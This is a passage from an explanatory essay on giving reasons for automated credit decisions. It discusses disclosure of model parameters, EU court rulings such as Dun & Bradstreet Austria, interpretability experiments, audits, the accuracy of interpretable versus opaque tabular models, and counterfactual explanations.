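| relu(x1 − x2) | 1.0 | 0 |
| relu(x2 − x1) | 0 | 1.0 |
| Gap | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Result | Flagged | Flagged |
| Gap after declaring 100 euros more | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Declared income that would avoid the flag | 1.5 to 2.5 | 2.5 to 3.5 |

The lender used the same weights for Anna and Ben, and both got the same output. But declaring more income makes Anna's gap larger and Ben's smaller. Declared income has a weight of +1 in one term and −1 in the other, and only the applicant's own figures determine which term is active. Someone who knows only the weights therefore can't tell whether declaring more income would widen or narrow a particular applicant's gap.

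The two flags also mean different things. Anna may have exaggerated her income to get a loan, or her employer may have paid her late. Ben declared less income than the lender observed, which is unlikely to help him get a loan, although a benefits office would worry about him much more than about Anna. If the lender sent them both the six weights, or the sentence "we flagged you because of your declared and observed income", the information would be true but wouldn't give either of them a reason for the flag.

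A disclosure sheet that leaves Anna to work out the reason for the result doesn't yet contain an explanation. A defender of disclosure could reply that nothing is missing, because the weights and her two figures fully determine the result, so anyone who has both can work out the reason. That's correct, and with six weights Anna could do it in her head, but she has the explanation only after she has done so.

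The work grows quickly with the size of the network. The neural network with 20,301 parameters has 200 intermediate values, and if it uses relu, each can be active or inactive. That allows up to 2^200 combinations, a number with 61 digits, though far fewer will occur in practice. A computer can find the combination that applies to a particular applicant almost instantly, then calculate whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower her score. So the lender can learn useful things about her case, but it has to run a calculation on her data, and publishing the 20,301 parameters doesn't do that for her.

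The parameters of a language model with 7 billion of them would fill 1.4 million pages at 5,000 numbers a page. A bigger problem than length is that the developer trained the model on all kinds of text, and the same parameters help to produce recipes, poems and opinions on loan applications. No single parameter is the weight for missed payments. If a bank instructed such a model to reject anyone who had ever missed a payment, the instruction would not change the published parameters, so a reader could not find the reason for a refusal by studying them.

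### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

The leading judgment on what a company has to disclose is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a customer, whom the Court calls CK, a contract worth 10 euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet (D&B) had assessed her automatically and found her insufficiently creditworthy.

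The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to give CK meaningful information about the logic involved. D&B went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it didn't have to tell her more. It had already told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". This statement about parameters was nearly useless, because CK didn't know what value D&B had assigned to her age or address and so couldn't tell whether either had counted against her. D&B had also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, although the phone company had turned her away for poor credit standing.

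An Austrian federal court found in 2019 that D&B had infringed the GDPR. But the Vienna city authorities, who were responsible for enforcing that decision, thought D&B had already told CK enough. She challenged them in Vienna's administrative court, which then had to determine exactly what D&B must hand over. It appointed an expert, who listed this minimum:

- the personal data that D&B had used to form each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
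- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that D&B had assigned to her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, such as an age band.

To let CK check that all this was accurate, D&B would also have to provide a list of other scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024), who gave the Court an independent opinion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* before it ruled, wrote that the expert wanted the list to include information on at least 25 comparable people, without anonymising them.

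For the loan applicant, the expert's list would consist of the formula, her three inputs, what each contributed to z, and the files of 25 strangers. That would be a fairly good disclosure for such a small model, except that it would compromise the strangers' privacy.

The CJEU reasoned instead that the GDPR gives people this information mainly so that they can express their point of view and contest the decision, which they can't do properly unless they understand the reasons for it. They therefore have a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, because neither is concise or intelligible. The company must meet the requirement even if its system is complicated.

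The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to explain how far a change in CK's data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation. Letter B contains two, and Anna and Ben could each get one that fits their own case. The CJEU left the final assessment to the Vienna court and presented counterfactuals as one option, so other kinds of explanation remain possible.

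The judgment rejects the "mere communication" of a "complex" formula, which leaves open whether a simple one could be enough. The loan model's table of points isn't complex or hard to understand, so a lender that sent it with the applicant's own total would have a good argument that it had complied. That argument wouldn't be available to a lender that sent the weights of its neural network.

However, CK's main problem was that D&B's information seemed to be false, and the expert designed the list so that she could catch a false explanation. Replacing the list with an intelligible explanation takes away this check. A counterfactual is easy to understand, but CK can't verify it without the model. The CJEU dealt with part of this problem by holding that CK could have access to the profile D&B had actually made for the phone company, and that D&B must explain why this profile differed from the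 score it had sent her. Where a company claims that the information includes trade secrets or other people's data, the authority or court receives it and decides how much the person may see. CK therefore depends on someone else to do the checking, much like the borrower in An's proposal for Chinese law.

### How later rulings apply it

The Administrative Court of Wiesbaden applied the judgment on 19 November 2025 to a man who had asked for a loan of 5,000 euros in 2018. SCHUFA had given the bank a score of 85.96% for him, which the bank classed as "significantly increased to high risk". He had no negative payment entries, and he had paid off a mortgage as agreed. According to PPC Land, the court held that SCHUFA must explain why his data produced that particular score. It must:

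- identify the data it actually used, including any information about his neighbourhood;
- rank the factors, starting with the one that affected the score most;
- explain why these factors help to predict repayment;
- describe how changes in his data would have altered the score.

SCHUFA doesn't have to reveal its formulas or the exact values of its coefficients. The court allowed appeals because of the case's importance.

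Under this ruling, a company can owe someone a full explanation without owing them any parameters. Some of the people in vzbv's report had nearly the opposite experience with SCHUFA's new score, since they could look up every point value but still couldn't get SCHUFA to discuss their own case. The requirement to say why the factors predict repayment also improves on a table of points, because SCHUFA would have to give the man with the flat some sort of answer. PPC Land reports that Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled in August 2025 that another credit agency, KSV1870, must explain the scoring procedure it had actually applied.

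These rights apply only if the score counts as an automated decision, and people often struggle to prove that it determined the outcome. Some German courts have dismissed claims for this reason, but others make it easier to prove. LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a ruling by a Bavarian regional court, presumes that a business that pays for scores relies on them unless someone shows otherwise. According to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, the regional court in Bamberg reached a similar conclusion from the commercial use of the score and letters from banks. Germany has also passed a new provision on scoring, section 37a of its Federal Data Protection Act, which was due to apply from November 2026. In its June report, vzbv expected the provision to strengthen consumers' rights to transparency if it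 addresses the problems people meet in practice.

Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of 'abusive' request for access* reported in March 2026 that the CJEU allows a company to refuse a request for data that a person makes solely to seek compensation. This limit shouldn't much affect a borrower who wants to know why a lender refused her.

### What people do with visible parameters

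The CJEU assumed that a complex formula wouldn't help people. Experiments suggest that even simple ones can have drawbacks.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. All participants saw the same apartments, and those who had a model saw the same predictions. The researchers varied whether the model had two inputs or eight, and whether participants could see its coefficients (its weights) or only its predictions. In the two-input model, each bathroom added $350,000 to the price and each square foot added $1,000.

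In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see the two-input model's coefficients were the best at guessing what it would predict. This supports the idea that disclosing a small model helps people understand it. But they didn't follow its predictions on ordinary apartments more closely than other participants did, even though they would have done better by accepting them.

People who could see the coefficients were also worse at noticing a serious mistake. The researchers included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model badly overpriced because it added the full amount for every bathroom. Participants who saw the coefficients gave estimates closer to the inflated price than those who didn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to match the rest of the United States, gave the same result.

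The researchers suspected that the numbers had distracted people from the strange apartment, and their later experiments support this. The disadvantage disappeared when participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, and also when the screen warned them that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. So a lender that shows people its weights could reduce the problem fairly easily by also pointing out what is unusual about their case.

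These participants were pricing strangers' apartments, whereas a refused borrower knows her own circumstances and has a reason to look for mistakes. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) came closer to her situation in *Credit where credit is due*, a study for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. They asked 8,860 adults to imagine being the applicant in five credit decisions and to accept or challenge each one. Three were wrongful refusals. In one, the algorithm used a false record of a debt collection. In another, it relied on a single input and ignored an income of £180,000. In the third, it ignored several relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

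Participants received one of four explanations. The simplest listed all the data available to the algorithm, but not how it used them. The second gave the importance and direction of the inputs, but no background on the data. The third covered only the inputs the algorithm considered and gave their importance, direction and source. The fourth added the exact decision rule to the third. The table shows how many people correctly challenged each wrongful refusal.

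| What participants saw | False record | Relied on one input | Ignored relevant facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of available data | 92% | 77% | 51% |
| Inputs, importance and background | 95% | 71% | 36% |
| The same, plus the exact rule | 93% | 59% | 31% |

More detail helped slightly with the false record, but adding the exact rule removed most of that gain. For the two refusals in which the algorithm's logic was faulty, people did worse with each additional layer of information. Yet the share who were confident that they could challenge a wrong decision rose from 72% among those who saw only the list of data to about 76% among those who also saw the rule, and the share who found the information sufficient rose from 62% to about 78%.

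Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see a rule start checking whether the algorithm followed it and stop asking whether it makes sense. They didn't design the experiment to test this explanation, and their algorithm was much simpler than a real lender's. They also used their own predictions of who would miss a payment to decide which refusals were wrong, so a participant who disagreed with them wasn't necessarily being careless. But the result fits the loan model rather well, because an applicant who has just recalculated 0.69 and found it correct may conclude that the refusal was right.

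The people in vzbv's report didn't make that mistake, since they challenged the criteria themselves. But they aren't typical, because they cared enough to go to an advice centre. A lender that discloses its rule should probably tell applicants that they may object to the rule as well as to the data. It should also test its letters by checking whether readers catch planted errors, because asking them whether the letter was helpful would give a misleadingly good result.

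### "Main parameters" and X's published code

EU law already requires online platforms to disclose parameters of a sort. Under Article 27 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), platforms that use recommender systems must set out the "main parameters" of those systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. These must include at least the criteria that matter most in deciding what a user sees, and the reasons for their relative importance. A 2019 EU regulation has similar rules for how marketplaces and search engines rank businesses, but it states that companies needn't disclose their algorithms.

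A platform could therefore comply without publishing any weights. But the duty also requires reasons for the relative importance of the factors, which the loan formula does not provide. A lender under the same duty would have to explain why one missed payment counts as much as 18,000 euros of income.

The duty concerns the system in general, so a user can't learn from the terms and conditions why her own post reached nobody. Article 17 of the DSA covers some of these cases separately. If a platform deliberately restricts a post, for example by demoting it for breaking the rules, it must give the user a statement of reasons that includes the relevant facts, the ground for the restriction and whether automation played a part. The legislators evidently didn't expect a list of main parameters to explain an individual decision.

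X has disclosed much more than the DSA requires. In March 2023, when it was still Twitter, the company published much of the source code for its recommendations and, soon afterwards, the weights it used to rank posts. A neural network with about 48 million parameters predicted how likely a user was to react to a post in various ways. The system multiplied each probability by a weight and added up the results. A like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 13.5, and a report for breaking the rules −369.

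Suppose the network gives a post a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a report. The like contributes 0.05, the reply 0.135 and the report −0.369, for a total of −0.184, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a report outweighs the like and the reply combined. Disclosing the weights is much more informative than Weibo's filing, which has a formula but no values. Anyone can see that the company valued a reply 27 times as much as a like, and can ask whether that rewards posts that start arguments.

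But the person who wrote this post still can't find out why it did badly. She would need to know that the network predicted a 0.1% chance of a report, and why, but the company published neither the network's trained parameters nor the data behind them. Engineers also kept changing the system, so the published weights described it only at one point in time. When X released the code for a newer system in January 2026, it left out the values of the weights, so outsiders could see how the system combined its predictions but not how much each one counted.

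### Disclosure to auditors

The best argument for disclosing parameters is that a refused applicant can benefit if an expert examines the model for her, even if she can't use the parameters herself. People benefit from food inspections in the same way, without visiting a factory.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues provide some good evidence for this, even though their participants did badly. The researchers used the model's coefficients to find an apartment it priced badly. An extra bathroom added $350,000 no matter how many bedrooms there were, so they could predict that the model would fail on an apartment with too many bathrooms. They note that this would have been harder with an opaque model. Readers of Twitter's code likewise soon found labels that marked whether an author was Elon Musk, a Democrat or a Republican. Twitter said it used the labels only for statistics, and removed them.

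An auditor could do the same with the loan formula. Someone who has lived at the same address for twelve years scores 1.2 higher than someone who has just moved, the same difference that 24,000 euros of income makes. The auditor can see from the formula alone that the model will penalize young people and anyone whose job requires moving. To find out whether it penalizes them too much, she needs data on how often they repay, which she can compare with how often the model predicts they will.

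An auditor learns little by reading a neural network's parameters and much more by running the model. She could test a lender's model on thousands of invented applicants who differ only in their address, and she would only need the lender to let her submit cases and see the results. Access to the parameters still helps. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who have it can search for failures more efficiently, examine how the model works inside and retrain it to look for hidden abilities. They also want auditors to see documentation and information about the training data, which the parameters don't contain.

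Kroll, Huey and colleagues are more sceptical, arguing in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), partly for the same reasons as Shen, that disclosing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for holding an organisation to account. For instance, even someone who understands the code perfectly can't tell from it whether the organisation used it for the decision in dispute. CK's case shows that this worry is realistic, since D&B's account of its scoring didn't match the result the phone company received.

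Their remedy is to design the system so that others can verify it. Before it makes any decisions, the lender publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model. This is a short string of characters computed from the model's file, and in practice nobody can produce a different file that gives the same string. If the applicant complains a year later, an auditor can check that the model the lender hands over is the one it committed to, and then run her data through it. This prevents the lender from changing the model's weights undetected. With more advanced cryptography, the lender could prove that it had applied the committed model without showing the model to anyone.

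These methods can show that the lender followed its own rule every time, but not that the rule is a good one. Kroll and colleagues accept that society has to settle separately which rules are acceptable. A lender could commit to the loan formula, apply it faultlessly for ten years and be unfair throughout to people who move for work.

In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Ananny and Crawford raise a broader objection. They doubt that people can hold a system to account just by looking inside it, because the system includes the people and institutions around the code. An auditor who received only the loan model's weights wouldn't know that the manager had raised the threshold from 0.65 to 0.80, or how often Ms Weber reverses a refusal, and for whom. Ananny and Crawford add that transparency achieves little if nobody has the power to act on what it reveals.

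The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit, and lets regulators demand an explanation of how the platforms' algorithms work. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly because it obstructed researchers' access to public data on the platform. X had published its code voluntarily, but researchers still couldn't get the data they needed to study how the system treated actual posts.

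A lender that chooses an auditor should therefore give her the threshold's history, the record of human overrides and the repayment data along with the parameters, and agree beforehand on what it will do if she finds a problem. It should also keep writing to applicants, because even a favourable audit doesn't explain why the lender refused any one of them.

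## Choosing a model: explainability and accuracy

The developer chooses what kind of model to build before the lender has to explain a refusal to an applicant. Developers can read the reasons for a decision directly from an interpretable model, but they need a separate method to produce reasons afterwards if the model is opaque. Those who choose an opaque model usually expect it to be more accurate. For data like a lender's, the difference in accuracy is often very small, although a new generation of pretrained models has widened it on many other problems.

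### How the models work

The table that subtracts 90 points for a missed payment is a scorecard. To build one, a developer typically divides each input into bands, uses data on past borrowers to fit a weight for each band, and rounds the weights to whole numbers. Górski notes that financial institutions often favour simple methods like this because their staff find them easy to work with.

A rule list is even shorter. A program searches through many possible conditions for a few that make few mistakes on past borrowers. For the loan, it might produce these:

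1. If the applicant has two or more missed payments, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if her income is at least 42,000 euros, grant the loan.
3. Otherwise, if she has no missed payments and an income of at least 26,000 euros, grant the loan.
4. Otherwise, refuse.

The reader goes down the list and stops at the first rule that applies. The applicant, with an income of 30,000 euros and one missed payment, reaches rule 4. She can see that she would have passed under rule 3 if she had missed no payments. The disadvantage of rule lists is their abrupt cutoffs. An applicant with one missed payment fails with an income of 41,900 euros but passes with 42,000.

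An additive model keeps the sum in the loan formula but replaces each weight with a curve:

z = f(income) + g(missed payments) + h(years at address)

The original formula adds 0.05 for an extra thousand euros whether the applicant earns 10,000 or 200,000, while an additive model can use an income curve that rises steeply at first and then flattens. To read the model, the applicant finds each of her three values on its own chart and adds up the results. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, calls such models highly interpretable if they are simple enough. But a model with 100 inputs has 100 charts, and many versions add more for pairs of inputs.

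Boosted trees are harder to follow. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions that leads to a number. The program fits one small tree to the past borrowers, a second to the errors that remain, and so on, often for hundreds of trees. The score is the sum of their outputs. A single tree is easy to read, but the missed payment may appear in 300 of them, combined each time with different incomes and addresses, so no single chart shows its effect.

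The explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model, uses the same technique but limits each tree to one input or one selected pair of inputs. The trees that use only income therefore add up to a single curve.

A neural network, such as the one with 20,301 parameters, mixes its inputs even more thoroughly than boosted trees do.

### The argument for interpretable models

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a rule-learning program trained on the same data learned the rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, because hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. A hospital that relied on the rule might have sent these patients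 home. The researchers decided against using the neural network, since it had probably learned the same pattern and they couldn't tell what else it had learned.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), using records of about 14,000 patients. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. An AUC of 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Their additive model scored about 0.86, slightly better than a random forest, an opaque model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. A doctor could also see the asthma effect in the additive model, and a developer could then remove it.

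A lender could easily make the same mistake. Suppose it used to lend to people with missed payments only if a relative guaranteed the loan. Most of those loans were repaid, so a model trained on them might learn that a missed payment is a good sign. In the loan formula, the −0.9 would become a positive number and any credit analyst would ask why, but nobody would see the mistake in a neural network.

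Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, examined COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In data on about 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, COMPAS was right about 65% of the time. A simple linear model with two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, was right about 67% of the time. They contrasted these two inputs with the 137 available to COMPAS, but its maker replied that the risk score uses only six of them. Even so, the secret commercial product was no more accurate than the two-input model. Both were wrong about a third of the time, which is a reason to doubt whether courts should rely on either.

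In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the inputs are meaningful facts, such as income or previous convictions, and the data has been carefully prepared. Many different models usually fit such data about as well as the best one, so at least one of them is likely to be simple.

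Rudin also argues that an explanation of an opaque model must sometimes be wrong. If a simpler account matched the model in every case, the developer could use that account instead. This is a good objection to summaries of how a model works, but a weaker one to statements about a single case. If the lender reruns its neural network without the missed payment and the network accepts the applicant, then "we would have granted the loan without the missed payment" is exactly true, even if no one understands the network.

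She proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs equally well. A milder alternative would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate the interpretable methods were. Even this would help the loan applicant, because a lender that had never tried a simple model couldn't say that it needed a complex one.

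### Recent comparisons on tables of figures

Rudin's claim is about tabular data, the kind a lender has, in which each row is a case and each column holds one fact about it. Researchers have tested the claim many times. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven additive models with seven common machine learning models on 20 datasets, in 68,500 runs, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

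Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built a larger benchmark, *TabArena*. They examined 1,053 datasets from earlier research and kept 51, rejecting the rest for reasons such as duplication, poor quality or small size. They then tuned most of the models by trying 200 random combinations of settings for each. The table gives AUC scores for four of the datasets. The boosted-tree column shows the best of three boosted-tree models, and the last column shows the best available pretrained model, a type of neural network. In three of the four rows, they ran the pretrained model with its default settings.

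| Task | Linear model | Additive model (EBM) | Boosted trees | Pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which borrowers will get into financial difficulty | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 | 0.866 |
| Which bank customers will leave | 0.773 | 0.864 | 0.870 | 0.874 |
| Which employees want to change jobs | 0.796 | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.805 |
| Which employees should get access to a system | 0.851 | 0.842 | 0.883 | 0.854 |

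On the borrower data, the additive model scores only 0.002 below the boosted trees, while the linear model, the same type as the loan formula, scores 0.026 below them. So the lender might gain some accuracy by moving from weights to curves, but almost none by giving up a readable model. On the system access data, the additive model does worse than both the boosted trees and the linear model. Its inputs are mostly codes for managers, departments and roles, and particular combinations of them probably matter a lot.

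Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, tested how well ten models could identify who had ever had a heart attack in a US health survey of 442,067 people. The EBM scored 0.843, logistic regression 0.841 and the best pretrained model 0.844. The choice of inputs mattered far more than the choice of model. Earlier studies had included a previous diagnosis and a chest scan, which are often results of heart disease being found. Removing these two inputs lowered every model's score by about 0.05, roughly eleven times the difference between the best and worst models.

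Bin Tareaf and colleagues also used the EBM's readability to investigate why it missed more heart attacks in women than in men. With one threshold for everyone, it detected about 75% of the women's heart attacks and 89% of the men's. Removing sex from the model still left a gap of about four percentage points, and the charts showed that sex had affected predictions partly in combination with age, general health and smoking. Editing the curves and adjusting the starting score for each sex reduced the gap to one point. Separate thresholds for men and women worked about as well and could also be applied to boosted trees, so the researchers didn't need a readable model to reduce the gap, although it helped them understand the unfairness.

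Pretrained tabular models provide the best argument on the other side. A developer trains such a model once, often on millions of artificial tables. A lender then gives it past borrowers' records and a new applicant's details, and it predicts whether she will repay without further training. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports an average score of 0.888 for one of these models, TabICL, against 0.862 for boosted trees on 24 datasets.

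Newer models have gone further. *TabAbax* (2026), a technical report on another pretrained model, includes the TabArena leaderboard as it stood in October 2026, with 99 entries. The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, as in chess, which are based on how often one method beats another. A lead of 400 points means an expected win on 91% of datasets. These are the results on the 38 classification datasets, which involve choosing between categories such as "will repay" and "will default":

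| Model | Elo | How much lower the best method's error was, on average |
|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2, the highest-rated pretrained model | 1,929 | 4% |
| LightGBM, boosted trees | 1,416 | 19% |
| EBM, additive | 1,302 | 22% |
| Linear | 1,070 | 32% |

Boosted trees should beat the additive model on about two datasets in three, but usually by little, since their average errors are similar. LimiX-2 should beat it on about 97%, and by a larger margin. If an additive model has an AUC of 0.865, its error is 0.135, and cutting that by 22% would raise the AUC to about 0.895. A lender should therefore not assume that the results from 2025 still hold. It also shouldn't count on gaining 0.03, because the 22% is an average over very different problems, and repayment depends on illness, divorce and redundancy, which no model can predict from an applicant's file.

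Pretrained models are also especially hard to explain by disclosing their parameters. The TabAbax classifier has about 29 million parameters, which would be the same for a bank and a hospital. They contain nothing about the bank's borrowers, whose records the model uses only when it makes a prediction. *TabAbax* warns that wrong or outdated records can make the predictions worse without any visible sign.

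Some researchers are trying to combine the two approaches. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a pretrained network that produces the curves of an additive model. Nobody can follow how the network produces them, but the applicant can read the finished curves, which determine her score.

Interpretable models also vary widely in quality. On one of seven datasets in *XNNTab* (2025), the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.476 for logistic regression, 0.844 for a decision tree, 0.878 for a neural network designed to be interpretable, and 0.942 for boosted trees. A developer who tried only logistic regression would have greatly overestimated the loss in performance from using an interpretable model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared interpretable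 methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification. Measurable features of a dataset didn't reliably predict which method would perform best either, so the developer has to try several.

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) sensibly recommends starting with a linear model or a decision tree, moving on to an additive model, and measuring how much accuracy each increase in complexity adds. The lender could then try boosted trees and a pretrained model, if only to find out how much accuracy it would give up by choosing a simpler model.

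### Images and text

The gap in accuracy is much larger for images. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so a model that assigns a weight to each pixel is neither accurate nor informative. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) reports that a linear model misread 12% of handwritten digits, while a neural network misread about 1%. The difference is greater for photographs, which are harder to classify than digits.

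Text is in between, because single words do carry meaning. A model that only counts words can classify nearly nine in ten film reviews correctly as positive or negative, though it can't distinguish "not good, just long" from "not long, just good". Large neural networks get more than 96% right.

Some image models are partly interpretable. In *This Looks Like That* (2019), Chen, Li and colleagues describe a network that identifies a bird by pointing to parts of the picture that resemble parts of known birds. Its accuracy was close to that of comparable opaque networks. A person can check whether the wing in one picture looks like the wing in another, but not how the network measured the resemblance.

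A lender that receives payslips as scanned images can still make its decisions with an interpretable model. It can use an opaque neural network only to read the income from the payslip, show the applicant the figure so that she can correct it, and then enter it into an additive model that makes the decision.

### What one percentage point is worth

Suppose a lender makes 10,000 decisions. An opaque model gets 81% of them right and an interpretable model 80%, so the opaque model makes 1,900 errors and the interpretable model 2,000. But if applicants and staff can use the interpretable model's reasons to correct 5% of its errors, that removes 100 of them, and the two models end up with the same number of errors.

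This result depends mainly on the assumption that nobody corrects any of the opaque model's errors. If reviewers corrected 2% of those (38), they would have to correct 138 of the interpretable model's errors, or 6.9%, for the two models to end up with the same number of errors. The example also assumes that reviewers never reverse a correct decision. If they did that 30 times with the interpretable model, they would need to correct 130 of its errors, or 6.5%.

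The calculation also counts every error equally, which a lender wouldn't do. In the loan example, a repaid loan earns one unit and a default costs four. If the 100 errors that the opaque model avoids are all bad loans, it saves the lender 400 units. With the explainable model, nearly all the errors corrected would be wrongful refusals, because people who get a loan by mistake seldom complain. Correcting a wrongful refusal earns the lender only one unit, so matching the saving would take 400 corrections, or 20% of the explainable model's errors. If wrongful refusals make up half of those errors, applicants and staff would have to correct 40% of the wrongful refusals.

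So a small lead in accuracy can disappear once people correct errors, but a lender has to find out whether it does. It can count how many refusals its reviewers reverse, and later check how many of those borrowers repay. The calculation is hardly necessary when the lead is large. If the opaque model were right 90% of the time, people would have to correct half of the interpretable model's errors to match it.

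### Accepting opacity

In 2020 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton asked people to imagine that they had cancer and could choose between two surgeons. One was an AI that couldn't explain how it worked and had a 90% cure rate. The other was a human with an 80% cure rate. He asked whether the AI surgeon should be illegal. Among 1,000 patients, the AI would cure 100 more than the human, and it would be hard to justify letting those 100 die for the sake of an explanation. The extra errors of a less accurate loan model also affect people, some of whom would have got a loan from the more accurate model.

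Like London's argument about aspirin, Hinton's example treats testing as a substitute for explanation. One reply is that the example assumes a gap of ten percentage points. That may be realistic for reading scans, but in the borrower data above, additive models and boosted trees performed almost equally well. Rudin argues that developers often accept a trade-off between explainability and accuracy without measuring it.

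Another reply is that a test may not reveal a model's mistakes. The pneumonia model would have passed a test on the hospital's own records, because those records contained the same misleading pattern about asthma. Only a trial in which doctors followed its advice could have exposed the mistake. The surgeon's cure rate presumably comes from real operations, so it is much better evidence. A lender could get comparable evidence by making loans to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse, but it would lose money on many of them, and few lenders would want to do that for long.

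An opaque model seems easiest to accept for a task like reading cancer scans, where it can be much more accurate than an explainable model and a biopsy soon shows whether it was right. It is harder to accept for loan decisions, where it may be only slightly more accurate and a default may take years to appear.

### What financial supervisors allow

Banks can't settle this question entirely for themselves, because supervisors check the models banks use for important decisions. In September 2025, the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, published *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a review of the problem. It covers guidelines from authorities in Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States.

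Most of these guidelines don't mention explainability directly, but they imply it. For instance, a bank must document a model's logic and limitations, and people who didn't build the model must check that it is sound. The authorities differ most clearly on models that a bank buys. US guidance lets the bank rely more on testing how the outputs respond to changes in the inputs. Under the Emirati standards, a bank must fully understand a bought model before regarding it as fit for purpose.

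Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that supervisors ask developers to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one, by showing how much better it performs in a variety of scenarios. This resembles the question about the simplest possible model that the EU's expert group dropped from its checklist. Supervisors could then allow a model that falls somewhat short of the standards for explainability, provided that its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" and the bank adds safeguards:

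- frequent tests of whether the outputs remain stable, including tests by outsiders;
- continuous monitoring and human oversight;
- circuit breakers, which stop the model automatically in extreme or unexpected situations;
- readiness to stop using the model quickly if it proves faulty.

They suggest stricter limits for models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold against losses. Supervisors could allow these models only for certain types of risk, or set an output floor, which is a minimum capital requirement that applies even if the model calculates a lower one. These suggestions are the authors' own views and don't bind supervisors.

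The proposal is reasonable and would put the burden of proof in the right place. A lead of 0.002 on the borrower data would surely not count as significantly better. A pretrained model with a lead of 0.03 might qualify if the lender could show that the lead persisted in a recession.

However, the safeguards mainly protect the bank and the financial system, not an individual applicant whose file wrongly shows a missed payment. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that the existing guidelines don't explicitly cover a bank's responsibility to its customers, and think the guidelines should. Until they do, a lender should use an opaque model only if it can also give each refused applicant a specific reason and show that the reason is true.

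## Producing reasons for one decision and checking that they are true

Post-hoc explanations are reasons that a separate method produces for an opaque model's decisions. Developers mostly use counterfactual explanations, like the two in Letter B, and attributions, which assign each input a share of the credit or blame for the output. Both methods also work on the loan formula, where anyone can check the results by hand.

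### The smallest change that alters the decision

Wachter and Mittelstadt had argued that the GDPR contains no right to an explanation, but they soon proposed a way to provide one. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), they and Russell suggested telling an applicant the smallest change to the facts about her that would have produced the result she wanted. They thought this could help her understand the decision, contest it or do better next time, without anyone having to explain the model.

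To find such a change, a program searches for an altered version of the applicant, x′, that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is her real facts, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered facts, and y′ is the output she needs, 0.80. The squared term grows as the output moves away from 0.80, and d(x, x′) grows as the altered facts move away from her real ones. The program raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to the target. The model's weights stay fixed.

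The loan formula is simple enough that the search isn't needed. The applicant's z is 0.8 and she needs 1.386, so she is 0.586 short. An extra 11,730 euros of income would close the gap, since 0.586 / 0.05 is 11.73, and so would about 5.9 more years at her address. Removing the missed payment would add 0.9 to z, which is more than she needs.

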